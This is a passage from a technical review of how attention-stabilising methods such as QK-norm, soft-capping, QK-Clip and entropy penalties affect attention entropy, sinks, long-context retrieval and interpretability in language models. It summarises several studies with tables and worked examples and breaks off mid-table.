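*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each query's entropy by its maximum, but a constant target for this normalised entropy can still be wrong. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over five relevant tokens has an entropy of 1.6 nats at any length, so its normalised entropy falls as the text gets longer. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy, even when tested on texts of the same length.

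Targets may also have to differ between heads and architectures. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports very similar patterns of entropy across layers and heads in two Qwen3 models of different sizes, but a different pattern in Llama 3.2. *AERO* (2024), a longer study of the private-inference models, learns a separate threshold for each head because heads have different roles. Each extra target adds flexibility, but someone has to choose it or find a reliable way to learn it.

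### Computing entropy without storing attention

An ordinary implementation of an entropy term needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention programs never store. For a layer with 32 heads, this table takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000, according to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026). The private-inference models avoided the problem by using at most 512 tokens.

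A modified program can compute entropy without the table, because

Hᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼzᵢⱼ

FlashAttention already computes the first part, and the second needs only one more running total per query. Volodichev and colleagues used this to collect entropy and several other statistics for detecting unsupported answers. For Qwen3-8B, collecting all of them added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. They collected the statistics only for answer tokens and only in the forward pass.

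Training also needs the gradient of the entropy, −aᵢⱼ(log aᵢⱼ + Hᵢ). The backward pass of *FlashAttention* (2022) already recomputes the attention weights in blocks, using extra memory that grows only linearly with the length of the text. Adding the entropy gradient would mean storing one more number per query. *VMonarch* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that returns entropy along with the attention output and includes a backward pass. It uses entropy to speed up attention in video models, not as a penalty, but the program suggests that memory need not prevent the use of an entropy term in a large model.

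### Entropy terms in language-model pretraining

In the most relevant pretraining experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied an early penalty on low attention entropy in the upper layers, and it barely improved perplexity. Their run didn't diverge without the penalty, so it couldn't show whether an entropy term would prevent divergence.

That model had 270 million parameters, and the private-inference models were smaller. No published pretraining run seems to have used an entropy penalty on a language model with a billion or more parameters. Developers of large models have had little reason to try this, since QK-norm and QK-Clip limit the logits directly and need no entropy target.

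## Do the remedies leave attention more or less localised?

Most of the evidence concerns QK-norm. Models trained with it give less attention to the tokens that a retrieval task needs, and they tend to do worse on long texts. It is unclear whether their attention is broader or narrower overall. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) measured much higher entropy with QK-norm in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, whereas Bertsch and colleagues measured lower entropy. No comparable measurements seem to exist for language models trained with soft-capping, QK-Clip or entropy penalties.

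### Four measures that can move apart

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not which tokens receive it. If a head puts 90% of its weight on one of 1,000 keys and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 1.0 nats whether that key is the first token, the previous token or the answer to a question. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which measures attention entropy in retrieval tasks, cautions that low entropy does not establish that the attended positions are relevant.

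Three other measures fill this gap: the weight on the attention sink, the weight on nearby tokens, and the weight on the tokens that a task needs. To measure the last, researchers usually hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, ask a question that only this sentence answers, and add up the attention on the needle.

Studies define the sink and the neighbourhood differently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) counts only the first token as the sink and leaves out the first query, which can attend only to itself. Bertsch and colleagues count the first 100 tokens as the sink and the 100 tokens before the query as its neighbourhood. Perfectly even attention would give the first 100 tokens 10% of the weight at position 1,000 but only 0.3% at position 32,000, so the same percentage can indicate a strong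 sink in a long text and no sink in a short one.

### Flatter attention in Cohere's models

Yang and colleagues at Cohere trained language models with eight billion parameters on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a mix of shorter texts and texts of up to 65,536 tokens. One model had ordinary attention with rotary position encoding. A second was the same but applied layer normalisation to the queries and keys. A third had ordinary attention and no position encoding.

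The ordinary model and the QK-norm model did almost equally well on standard measures. Their validation losses were 1.52 and 1.53, and they scored 48.6% and 48.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But in needle tests with 65,536 tokens, the ordinary model scored 9.8 out of 10 and the QK-norm model scored 7.9.

To find out why, they placed a needle about halfway through a text and measured the attention from the question and answer tokens to each part of it. The table gives averages over all heads and layers:

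| Tokens in the text | Attention | First 10 tokens | Needle | Other text | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 38.6% | 3.3% | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| 8,000 | QK-norm | 2.4% | 1.7% | 80.2% | 15.7% |
| 32,000 | Ordinary | 35.4% | 2.0% | 43.4% | 19.2% |
| 32,000 | QK-norm | 0.6% | 0.6% | 85.2% | 13.6% |
| 128,000 | Ordinary | 34.6% | 0.10% | 47.5% | 17.8% |
| 128,000 | QK-norm | 0.1% | 0.04% | 89.9% | 9.9% |

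With QK-norm, the sink almost disappeared, but its weight went to irrelevant text rather than the needle. Excluding the sink makes the contrast between the models even larger. At 32,000 tokens, the needle received 3.1% of the remaining attention in the ordinary model and 0.6% in the QK-norm model.

The results for nearby tokens are mixed. The QK-norm model gave less weight to the question and answer, which are the closest tokens to the queries. But its attention favoured recent tokens more strongly in Yang and colleagues' plots of the rest of the text. Those plots leave out the first ten tokens and the last 3% of the text (about 3,800 tokens at the longest length). The QK-norm model may therefore have attended less to the closest tokens but more to text a little further back.

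Yang and colleagues argue that QK-norm discards the lengths of queries and keys, which brings the logits closer together and flattens attention. This fits the limit QK-norm places on logits, but they do not report the learned gains, so we can't tell whether the models were close to that limit.

Attention to the needle doesn't fully determine retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, the model without position encoding gave the needle 3.3% of its attention, more than the ordinary model did, but its score at 65,536 tokens was lower, at 9.0. It was also weaker in general, with a validation loss of 1.58.

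Averages over layers can also hide large differences between them. Yang and colleagues at Cohere trained another model in which layers with and without position encoding alternate. At 32,000 tokens, the layers without it gave 33% of their attention to the first ten tokens and 7.7% to the needle, while the layers with it gave 0.5% and 0.04%. The researchers based their final design on this difference between the layers, and left out QK-norm because of the attention patterns QK-norm had produced.

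### The size of the entropy gap

For texts of 8,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues report an entropy of 6.02 for the ordinary model and 10.71 for the QK-norm model. These figures can't be in nats, because the maximum for 8,000 keys is 9.0 nats. They do fit if the unit is bits. Converted to nats, the values are:

| Tokens in the text | Ordinary attention | QK-norm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
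| 32,000 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 128,000 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 11.8 |

At 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model's attention has the same entropy as an even spread over 65 tokens, compared with about 1,700 tokens for the QK-norm model.

Part of this gap may come from the missing sink. Papamichalis and Ruane's formula separates the sink from the rest of a row, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much. If the first ten tokens count as a single sink, the entropy among the other tokens at 8,000 tokens is 5.7 nats in the ordinary model and 7.5 in the QK-norm model. Excluding the sink therefore reduces the gap from 3.3 to 1.8 nats, so the sink would account for a little under half of it. At 128,000 tokens, the gap falls from 4.5 to 2.7 nats.

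This estimate applies a formula for single rows to averages, and it assumes that the reported entropies include the sink. If the entropies exclude the sink, as the plots do, the whole gap comes from the other tokens. Either way, the averaged attention was broader with QK-norm even among tokens other than the sink.

### Twenty-six matched models

Bertsch and colleagues studied QK-norm as one of several design choices that could make it harder to extend a model to long texts. In August 2026 they released OlmPool, a set of 26 language models, each with seven to eight billion parameters. The models share their data, tokeniser and learning-rate schedule. They differ in whether they use QK-norm, where they place layer normalisation, how many query heads share each set of keys and values, how long their training texts were, and whether three of every four layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens.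 Each model was trained on 140 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts.

The researchers measured attention on 100 long documents: books, government reports, legal texts and PDFs from the web. They computed the entropy of each head at positions 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000. Models with QK-norm had lower entropy and put less weight on the sink. The researchers also measured the weight on the preceding 100 tokens, but they don't describe in their analysis how QK-norm affected it.

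In the needle tests, Bertsch and colleagues first measured attention when the models had just finished reading the prompt. Models with QK-norm always gave the needle less attention than those without it, whether normalisation was layerwise or headwise. The researchers then looked for retrieval heads during generation, which attend to the source tokens while the model copies them into its answer. The models hardly differed, but all their retrieval-head scores were very low. The researchers suggest that the models may have been too weak for the test to identify such heads, so the lack of a difference is not good evidence that QK-norm leaves retrieval heads intact.

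Attention to the needle correlated at most slightly with performance on the long-context benchmarks. Sink strength was a better predictor (R² = 0.38), and models with stronger sinks scored higher. Bertsch and colleagues think that an ordinary transformer uses the sink to discard unneeded attention.

Their correlation doesn't mean that a model needs a sink to handle long texts. Rizwan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with gated attention, which lets a head reduce its output when it has nothing to add. The gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, the score at 128,000 tokens rose from 31.7 to 58.8. A weaker sink therefore seems harmless, or even useful, when heads have another way to reduce their output. QK-norm doesn't provide one, which could explain why Cohere's model put so much attention on irrelevant text.

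### The cost on long texts

The main comparisons in OlmPool change two things at once. Switching the Olmo 3 design to layer normalisation before each sub-layer and removing QK-norm raised its HELMET score by about 6 points. Making the opposite changes to the Llama 3 design lowered its score by 3.8 points. HELMET tests retrieval, question answering, reranking and learning from examples, and both figures are for texts of 32,000 tokens.

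A few of the models make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Design | Version | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style | No QK-norm | 57.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama-style | QK-norm | 59.4 | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama-style | QK-norm and later layer normalisation | 58.2 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| Olmo-style | No QK-norm | 59.6 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| Olmo-style | QK-norm | 57.2 | 46.3 | 39.1 |
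| Olmo-style | QK-norm and later layer normalisation | 58.4 | 47.5 | 41.1 |

At 8,000 tokens, QK-norm raised the score in one design and lowered it in the other. At 64,000 tokens, it lowered the score by 6.0 points in the Llama-style model and by 8.7 in the Olmo-style model. Moving layer normalisation changed the score in opposite directions in the two designs, so QK-norm is the more likely cause of the consistent drop.

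Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. When two runs differed only in their random starting weights, their scores on long-context benchmarks differed by an average of 7.7% of the full range of scores, and by up to 17%. For HELMET at 32,000 tokens, these are about 2 and 4.5 points. The Llama-style model's one-point loss at that length is well within this variation, but the Olmo-style model's 7.4-point loss exceeds it.

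On average, models with QK-norm had fewer training steps with extreme gradients, which is the benefit developers use it for. But short tests would not have revealed the harm to long-context performance, because neither training loss nor ordinary benchmarks predicted long-context scores well.

In the attention measurements, the effect of QK-norm is harder to separate from that of other design choices. Of the 18 models with QK-norm, 15 also place layer normalisation after each sub-layer, while all eight models without QK-norm place it before. Windowed layers are also more common among the models with QK-norm, at 12 of 18 compared with 3 of 8. These choices may therefore partly explain the difference in entropy.

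### Evidence and distractors in short texts

Tao and colleagues compared ordinary attention and QK-norm on much shorter texts. Their largest models have seven billion parameters but were trained on only 20 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. At that size, the two methods gave almost the same loss and similar accuracy on eight standard tasks (55.9% for ordinary attention and 55.5% for QK-norm).

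They inserted relevant evidence into distracting text and measured how strongly the last token of the question attended to the evidence compared with the distractors. The prompts with one needle ranged from 32 to 600 tokens. The table gives this contrast, averaged over all layers of the largest models:

| Prompt | Ordinary attention | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.338 |
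| Two needles | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
| Three needles | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.506 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.386 |

QK-norm lowered the contrast by 13% with one needle but by less than 1% with three. The direction agrees with the studies of long texts, though these prompts are much too short for the limit on logits to matter much.

QK-MAP, the alternative that Tao and colleagues developed, had the highest contrast in every test. It first turns each token's vector x into

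Φ(x) = [cos(xW + b), sin(xW + b)]

and then computes the query and key from Φ(x). W and b are learned. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the squared length of Φ(x) is the same for every token, namely the number of columns in W. A longer x changes the pattern of sines and cosines instead. This keeps information about length without letting the features grow. The version in the table also adds a learned multiple of x, which stays bounded because the network normalises x beforehand.

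QK-MAP's advantage over QK-norm grew from 25% at 32 tokens to 85% at 600. Attention can therefore have good contrast even when the inputs to the query and key projections are bounded. But the sines and cosines also make queries and keys more flexible functions of the token, so the preserved length information may not explain the whole improvement.

### Lengths within each head

The key-swapping test described earlier exchanged the length of each token's full key vector, which covers all heads in a layer. Tao and colleagues also exchanged the lengths separately for each head, using the same models with 190 million parameters:

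| Exchanged lengths | Loss increase, ordinary attention | Loss increase, QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Full key | 0.188 | 0.00012 |
| Key in each head | 0.769 | 0.628 |
| Full query | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
| Query in each head | 0.176 | 0.102 |

These models use layerwise QK-norm, which fixes a token's total length but allows its division among the heads to vary. The large increase from the separate exchange shows that the QK-norm model relied heavily on this division. A token could still attract strong attention in a few heads if its keys in the other heads were short. Headwise QK-norm would prevent this, so results from layerwise models may not apply to headwise models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

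### How much the sink shrinks

QK-norm did not consistently weaken the attention sink in Tao and colleagues' models. The table gives the average share of attention on the first token in 11 kinds of text, and the share it would receive if attention were perfectly even. All values include the first query, which raises them considerably for short texts.

| Tokens in the text | Even attention | Ordinary attention | QK-norm |
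|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.7% | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| 64 | 7.4% | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| 128 | 4.2% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 256 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| 512 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

QK-norm slightly reduced attention to the first token in shorter texts and slightly increased it in texts of 128 tokens or more. In Cohere's models, by contrast, the first ten tokens' share of attention fell from more than a third to almost nothing.

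*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also found only a small effect. It trained seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens and measured the share of heads with a sink, using Gu and colleagues' measure. The share was 46.0% in the standard model and 44.7% in a model that also normalised each block's output. It was 42.0% when that second model normalised only the queries and keys instead of the whole input to attention.

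Other choices had a much larger effect on the share of heads with a sink, which ranged from 18.6% to 51.5% across learning rates from 7.5×10⁻⁵ to 1.2×10⁻³. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the share to 63.3%. When the loss counted only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens before them, the share fell to 13.0%, with no change in perplexity.

These results help explain why studies disagree about the sink. Tao and colleagues trained their models on only 20 billion tokens, and even with ordinary attention the first token received just three times its even share at 512 tokens. Cohere's ordinary model was trained on far more data and had a much stronger sink for QK-norm to weaken. But training length can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* had plenty of sinks, and normalising queries and keys left most of them in place.

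The same experiment also shows that a model can keep its sinks while losing nearly all of its massive activations, which are extremely large entries in the vectors of a few tokens. The largest activation fell from 3,818 in the standard model to 520 with normalised outputs and 92 with normalised queries and keys.

### Explaining the conflict over entropy

Yang and colleagues and Bertsch and colleagues agree that QK-norm weakens the sink, reduces attention to the needle and harms performance on long texts. They disagree only about entropy, and their experiments differ in many ways:

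| | Cohere's models | OlmPool |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 750 billion tokens | 140 billion tokens |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on short and long texts | 10 billion tokens of long texts |
| Text for measuring entropy | Needle tests | Ordinary documents |
| Length or position | 8,000 to 128,000 | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| Entropy | "Aggregated" over samples and layers | Measured for each head |
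| QK-norm | Layer normalisation in each head | RMSNorm, layerwise in 15 of 18 models |
| Other changes with QK-norm | None | Often layer-norm placement and windowed layers |

Context length alone can't explain the disagreement. The tested ranges overlap between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues found higher entropy with QK-norm at every length they tried. The different units don't explain it either, since converting bits to nats doesn't change which entropy is higher.

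The attention sink makes the conflict harder to explain. Weakening the sink should normally raise entropy, because its weight spreads across many tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), which relaxes the rule that attention weights sum to one, reports higher entropy and less concentration on the first token, as expected. In OlmPool, the sink weakened but entropy fell.

For the sink to weaken and total entropy to fall in the same head, attention among the remaining tokens has to sharpen a lot. Suppose the sink has 40% of the weight and the entropy among the other tokens is 6.0 nats, so the total is 4.3 nats. If the sink's share drops to 2%, the total falls only if the entropy among the other tokens drops below about 4.3 nats, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 400 tokens to one over 70. These numbers are only illustrative, and OlmPool's sink is a region of 100 tokens,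 within which attention could itself be spread out. But a weaker sink clearly does not explain the lower entropy.

Averaging attention weights across heads before computing entropy could reverse which of two models appears sharper. Suppose that in one model, each of 160 heads gives half its weight to the first token, the sink, and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 tokens. Each head has an entropy of 4.1 nats. In a second model, each head spreads all its weight evenly over its own set of 50 tokens, which gives 3.9 nats, so its heads are sharper. But if each model's heads together cover a text of 8,000 tokens evenly, apart from the sink, the averaged weights have an entropy of 5.2 nats in the first model and 9.0 in the second. Averaging preserves the sink because all the first model's heads share it, but it flattens the second model's peaks because they fall on different tokens.

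This could reconcile the two results if QK-norm makes individual heads sharper but removes the sink they share. It depends on how Yang and colleagues computed entropy, which their description leaves unclear. They refer to the entropy of the aggregated attention distribution, which suggests that they averaged the weights first, but their description of averaging across samples and layers could mean that they averaged the entropies. If this reconciliation is correct, their explanation that QK-norm brings logits closer together would not follow from the entropy figures, although the low attention to the needle would still need explaining.

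The learning rate and the test text could matter too. Cohere's peak learning rate was 0.007, and high learning rates can make the logits of ordinary attention grow quickly. This may have made the ordinary model's attention unusually sharp, so that attention with QK-norm looked broad by comparison. In the needle tests, the queries belonged to a question with one relevant sentence, so sharp attention would be more useful there than on an ordinary document. Neither study measured entropy on both kinds of text or reported the size of the logits, so these explanations remain untested.

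The kind of QK-norm may account for part of the difference. Heads can sharpen less under headwise normalisation, so entropy should be higher in Cohere's model than in most of OlmPool's. But this doesn't explain why layerwise QK-norm would reduce entropy below that of ordinary attention. OlmPool's windowed layers, which are more common among the models with QK-norm, offer a more direct explanation. A layer that can attend to only 4,096 tokens has an entropy of at most 8.3 nats, compared with 10.4 nats for one that can attend to 32,000.

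The most plausible explanations are thus averaging and the differences that accompany QK-norm in OlmPool, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm either. They do show that entropy isn't a simple guide to long-context ability. Yang and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of poor retrieval, but Bertsch and colleagues found that models with high entropy did better. The share of attention on the needle is more consistent, since QK-norm lowered it in both studies, but it also predicts performance only loosely.

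### The other remedies

There is much less evidence on the other remedies. The entropy curves for σReparam show broader attention than in an ordinary vision transformer, but they don't show how much of that attention goes to the sink, nearby tokens or relevant tokens.

No published study seems to compare any of the four measures in matched language models with and without soft-capping. Whether a cap would shift weight between the sink and the needle depends on how large their logits are, and Gemma 2's technical report doesn't address this.

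Tao and colleagues trained a model with QK-Clip, but only at 370 million parameters, and they reported only its accuracy. It averaged 45.5% on the eight tasks, compared with 45.4% for ordinary attention and 45.9% for QK-norm. They measured attention to the first token and to evidence only in the seven-billion-parameter models, none of which used QK-Clip.

*MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* provides the closest evidence on QK-Clip's effect on attention, though it did not measure how attention changed. The largest logits in its Qwen model belong to sink heads, so clipping would affect the sink first. In a fine-tuning run on tool use, clipping occurred eight times, each time in a single head, with factors as low as 0.56.

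The effect would depend on how far the sink's logit is above those of the other keys. If it is 12 higher than the logits of 999 other keys, the sink receives 99% of the weight, and multiplying all the logits by 0.56 reduces its share to 45%. If it is 30 higher, the same factor leaves the sink with more than 99.9%. QK-Clip could therefore weaken some sinks considerably and leave others almost unchanged, even when it scales their logits by the same factor.

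Entropy penalties change attention entropy by design, but studies of them have not tracked how attention weight moves among the sink, nearby tokens and relevant tokens in a language model.

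## Are models trained with these remedies easier to interpret?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The way each remedy computes attention suggests that σReparam and QK-Clip leave a model about as easy to analyse as one with ordinary attention. Soft-capping adds a small complication, and QK-norm adds a larger one that researchers can partly work around. The best evidence that training can make attention easier to interpret comes from a different method, which trains a pretrained model further with a penalty on connections between tokens.

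### A map and a mechanism

People who study attention usually want either a map of which tokens mattered for an output or a mechanism that explains why a head attends to those tokens. A map might, for example, shade each word according to its attention weight. A mechanism is ideally a rule that can be read from the model's weights and that predicts what the head will do on new texts.

Sharper attention should help more with reading an attention map than with finding the mechanism behind it. If a query puts 99% of its weight on one key, there is little doubt about where the head took its information from. Finding the mechanism depends more on how the network computes its attention logits, and the remedies change that computation in different ways.

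### Why a sharp map can mislead

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. As Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with how much each input mattered, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Others replied that the weights can be meaningful under certain conditions. Sharpness doesn't settle the argument, because a head can put nearly all its weight on an attention sink that contributes almost nothing to the output.

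Even when the attended token does matter, the word at that position may not show why. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 applied to a text about a trip to Zambia. The head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and added information about Zambia to the vector for "a".

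The later head seems to detect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The original map was sharp and correctly showed that the head attended to "a", but a reader could not have guessed from that word what the head seems to detect.

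A head can also have several unrelated functions. Another head in the same model attends between the two parts of a year such as 1776, between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. An attention map of a single text might show only one of these functions.

### Splitting a logit into features

To find out why a head attends to a token, researchers can split the logit into parts. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors of two tokens, and B the head's query-key matrix. Leaving aside position encoding and any normalisation, the logit is

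zᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ / √d

This is a bilinear function, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. If xᵢ is a sum of vectors uₐ and xⱼ is a sum of vectors v_b, then

zᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b uₐᵀ B v_b / √d

Each term is the contribution of one pair of parts, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. The split is useful if the parts correspond to recognisable properties, or features, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

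*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its example, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate interactions raised the logit for attending to "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "token after Mary", and a query feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matched the same feature in the key. The cross terms between these two pairs contributed little.

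The researchers also checked that such features affect the output. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

The sum explains one key's logit, but the attention weight also depends on the logits of all the other keys. Kamath and colleagues can calculate contributions for those keys too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. The dictionary also leaves part of each vector unexplained, and this part enters the sum as an error term.

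Other methods start from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into simpler components and writes the query-key matrix as a sum over pairs of them. How strongly the components in a pair can interact is then a number that doesn't depend on the text.

Rotary position encoding complicates this because it rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The logit is still bilinear, but its matrix depends on the distance between the tokens. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a post on a researcher's blog, describes an attempt to base the analysis on a single fixed matrix.

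### What QK-norm does to the sum

With headwise QK-norm, and ignoring position encoding and the small constant ε, the logit becomes

zᵢⱼ = √d · qᵢᵀ Γ kⱼ / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖)

Here Γ is a diagonal matrix, and each diagonal entry is the product of the corresponding query and key gains. The numerator is still bilinear in the two tokens' vectors, with one fixed matrix. The denominator contains the lengths of the query and the key, which depend on all the features that the head reads from each token.

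Suppose a query is the sum of two parts at right angles, A with length 3 and B with length 4, and a key of length 8 points in A's direction. In ordinary attention with d = 64, the logit is 3 × 8 / √64 = 3. A contributes all of it, so removing B leaves the logit unchanged.

With QK-norm and gains of one, the query has length 5 before normalisation and its cosine with the key is 0.6, so the logit is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. If the lengths are held fixed, the logit is still the sum of the contributions from A and B, which are 4.8 and zero. But removing B shortens the query to 3, which raises the cosine to 1 and the logit to 8. B therefore lowered the logit by 3.2, even though its contribution to the sum was zero.

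The sum can therefore give the logit that the model computed, but it may not correctly predict how that logit would change if a feature were removed. All of a query's logits are divided by the query's length, so B acts like a higher temperature and leaves the ranking of the keys unchanged. A feature in a key can also affect the ranking, because each key's logit is divided by that key's own length.

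Key lengths also prevent another simplification in models with QK-norm. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) writes each query and key as an average plus a part specific to the token, which splits a logit into four terms. In attention without position encoding or QK-norm, the two terms that contain the average key are the same for every key a query can attend to. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so an analyst can drop both terms. QK-norm divides each key by its length, which makes these terms differ between keys, so the analyst has to keep them.

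### How much of this is new?

Ordinary transformers have a milder version of the same problem. Most of them normalise each token's vector before computing queries and keys, so their logits already contain two lengths that depend on the input. Kamath and colleagues recommend replacing this normalisation with a linear approximation around the actual input. The simplest way is to hold the length fixed, and the same approach should work for QK-norm.

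QK-norm doesn't necessarily increase the number of lengths in the logit's denominator. If the model first applies RMSNorm to the token vectors and has no bias terms, the lengths of the token vectors cancel, because QK-norm gives the same result however long the query and key are. The denominator still has two lengths, but they are those of the query and the key instead of the two token vectors.

Holding these lengths fixed is probably a worse approximation, though. A token's vector has thousands of entries and carries information for the whole network, so removing one feature usually changes its length very little. A head's query may have only 128 entries and depend mainly on a few features, as in the example with A and B, so removing one can change its length much more. Layerwise QK-norm, as in OLMo 3, may reduce this problem because it uses the query's length across all heads. But a feature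 that only one head reads then changes the scale of the logits in every other head.

The sum also remains exact if the analysis starts from the normalised queries and keys. Lee and colleagues work with queries and keys directly. To isolate a feature, they average the products of query and key vectors over pairs that match on the feature and subtract the same average for pairs that don't:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

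The leading singular vectors of ΔC give the directions in which the head represents the feature. In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved much more attention from items of one category to items of another than swapping along five random directions did. The swap did not move all the attention, so the heads must use other features as well.

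They applied the same method to Qwen 3-4B, which has QK-norm. Luger and colleagues provide their tool for all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, another model with QK-norm. Normalisation therefore doesn't rule out this kind of analysis, but neither project compares models that differ only in whether they use normalisation. Lee and colleagues' method also requires someone to choose the feature in advance, and it explains attention in terms of queries and keys. Tracing queries and keys back to a token's features still involves the lengths.

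QK-MAP, Tao and colleagues' alternative to QK-norm, makes the problem harder. It uses sines and cosines to mix a token's features before the network computes queries and keys, so holding a length constant doesn't restore the sum.

### Soft-capping, σReparam and QK-Clip

Soft-capping leaves the logit bilinear until the last step, so the features' contributions add up exactly before the cap but not after it. Suppose the cap is 50 and two features contribute 50 each. The cap turns their total of 100 into 48.2. Without one of them, the total is 50 and the capped logit is 38.1, so removing half of the uncapped logit lowers the result by only about a fifth. When the logits are around 10, the cap hardly changes them, and the contributions still nearly add up.

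Soft-capping is easier to handle than the lengths in QK-norm because the cap is a fixed curve that depends only on the logit and never changes the ranking of the keys. An analyst can split the uncapped logit into its contributions and apply the curve afterwards. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a forum post, looks at interactions between features in a middle layer of Gemma 2, which uses soft-capping.

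σReparam and QK-Clip leave nothing extra to handle, because the finished model has ordinary weight matrices. It computes its logits in the usual way, and the sum works as it does in ordinary attention. An entropy penalty doesn't change the formula either, since it acts only through the loss.

σReparam could even make the sum more accurate where it replaces layer normalisation, as it did in some of Zhai and colleagues' models. No length that depends on the input then remains in the logit, so the sum gives the exact effect of removing a feature from a query. However, today's large language models all seem to keep some form of layer normalisation.

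The logit formula doesn't show how many features a head uses or how many heads share a task. A model with the simplest formula could still have the most complicated circuits, which are the sets of heads and other components that together carry out a task.

### Does QK-norm remove a hidden signal?

QK-norm may also make attention easier to interpret. In ordinary attention, a token can receive a lot of weight because its key matches the query or because its key has a large norm, and the attention map doesn't show which. Under headwise QK-norm with equal gains, each logit is a constant times the cosine between query and key, so a higher logit always means a closer match.

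The key-swapping experiments by Tao and colleagues support only part of this argument, because under their layerwise QK-norm much of the signal remained in how each token's vector length was divided among the heads.

Removing the signal may also just move it elsewhere, since a key can still attract attention by pointing in a direction that many queries share. The signal could then be easier to find, because it would appear as a feature that interacts with many queries, or harder, because that direction might carry other information too. Tao and colleagues treat the lost length information as a drawback for the model, and they did not test whether attention became easier to explain.

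The signal is also fairly easy to find, since anyone with access to the model can measure the length of every key and report it next to the attention map. For someone studying mechanisms, this is probably easier than dealing with lengths in the denominator. QK-norm may still help readers who only look at the map.

### Sparse attention and smaller circuits

The most direct evidence that a change in training can simplify attention comes from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They continued training pretrained language models with a penalty on the number of attention edges. An edge is a pair of tokens between which a head passes information. In ordinary softmax attention, every weight is above zero, so even a very sharp head has an edge between each token and every token it can attend to.

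To remove edges completely, they added a gate to each pair of tokens. The gate for query i and key j is open with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ · kⱼ))

If the gate is closed, the head passes nothing from token j to token i, whatever the softmax weight. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of edges. Training minimises this number while keeping the ordinary loss at or below a target τ:

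minimise Σ pᵢⱼ over all layers, subject to loss ≤ τ

A multiplier automatically increases the pressure to remove edges while the loss is below the target and decreases it when the loss rises above the target.

The researchers retrained all the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model on texts of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, they used texts of 512 tokens and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

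| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
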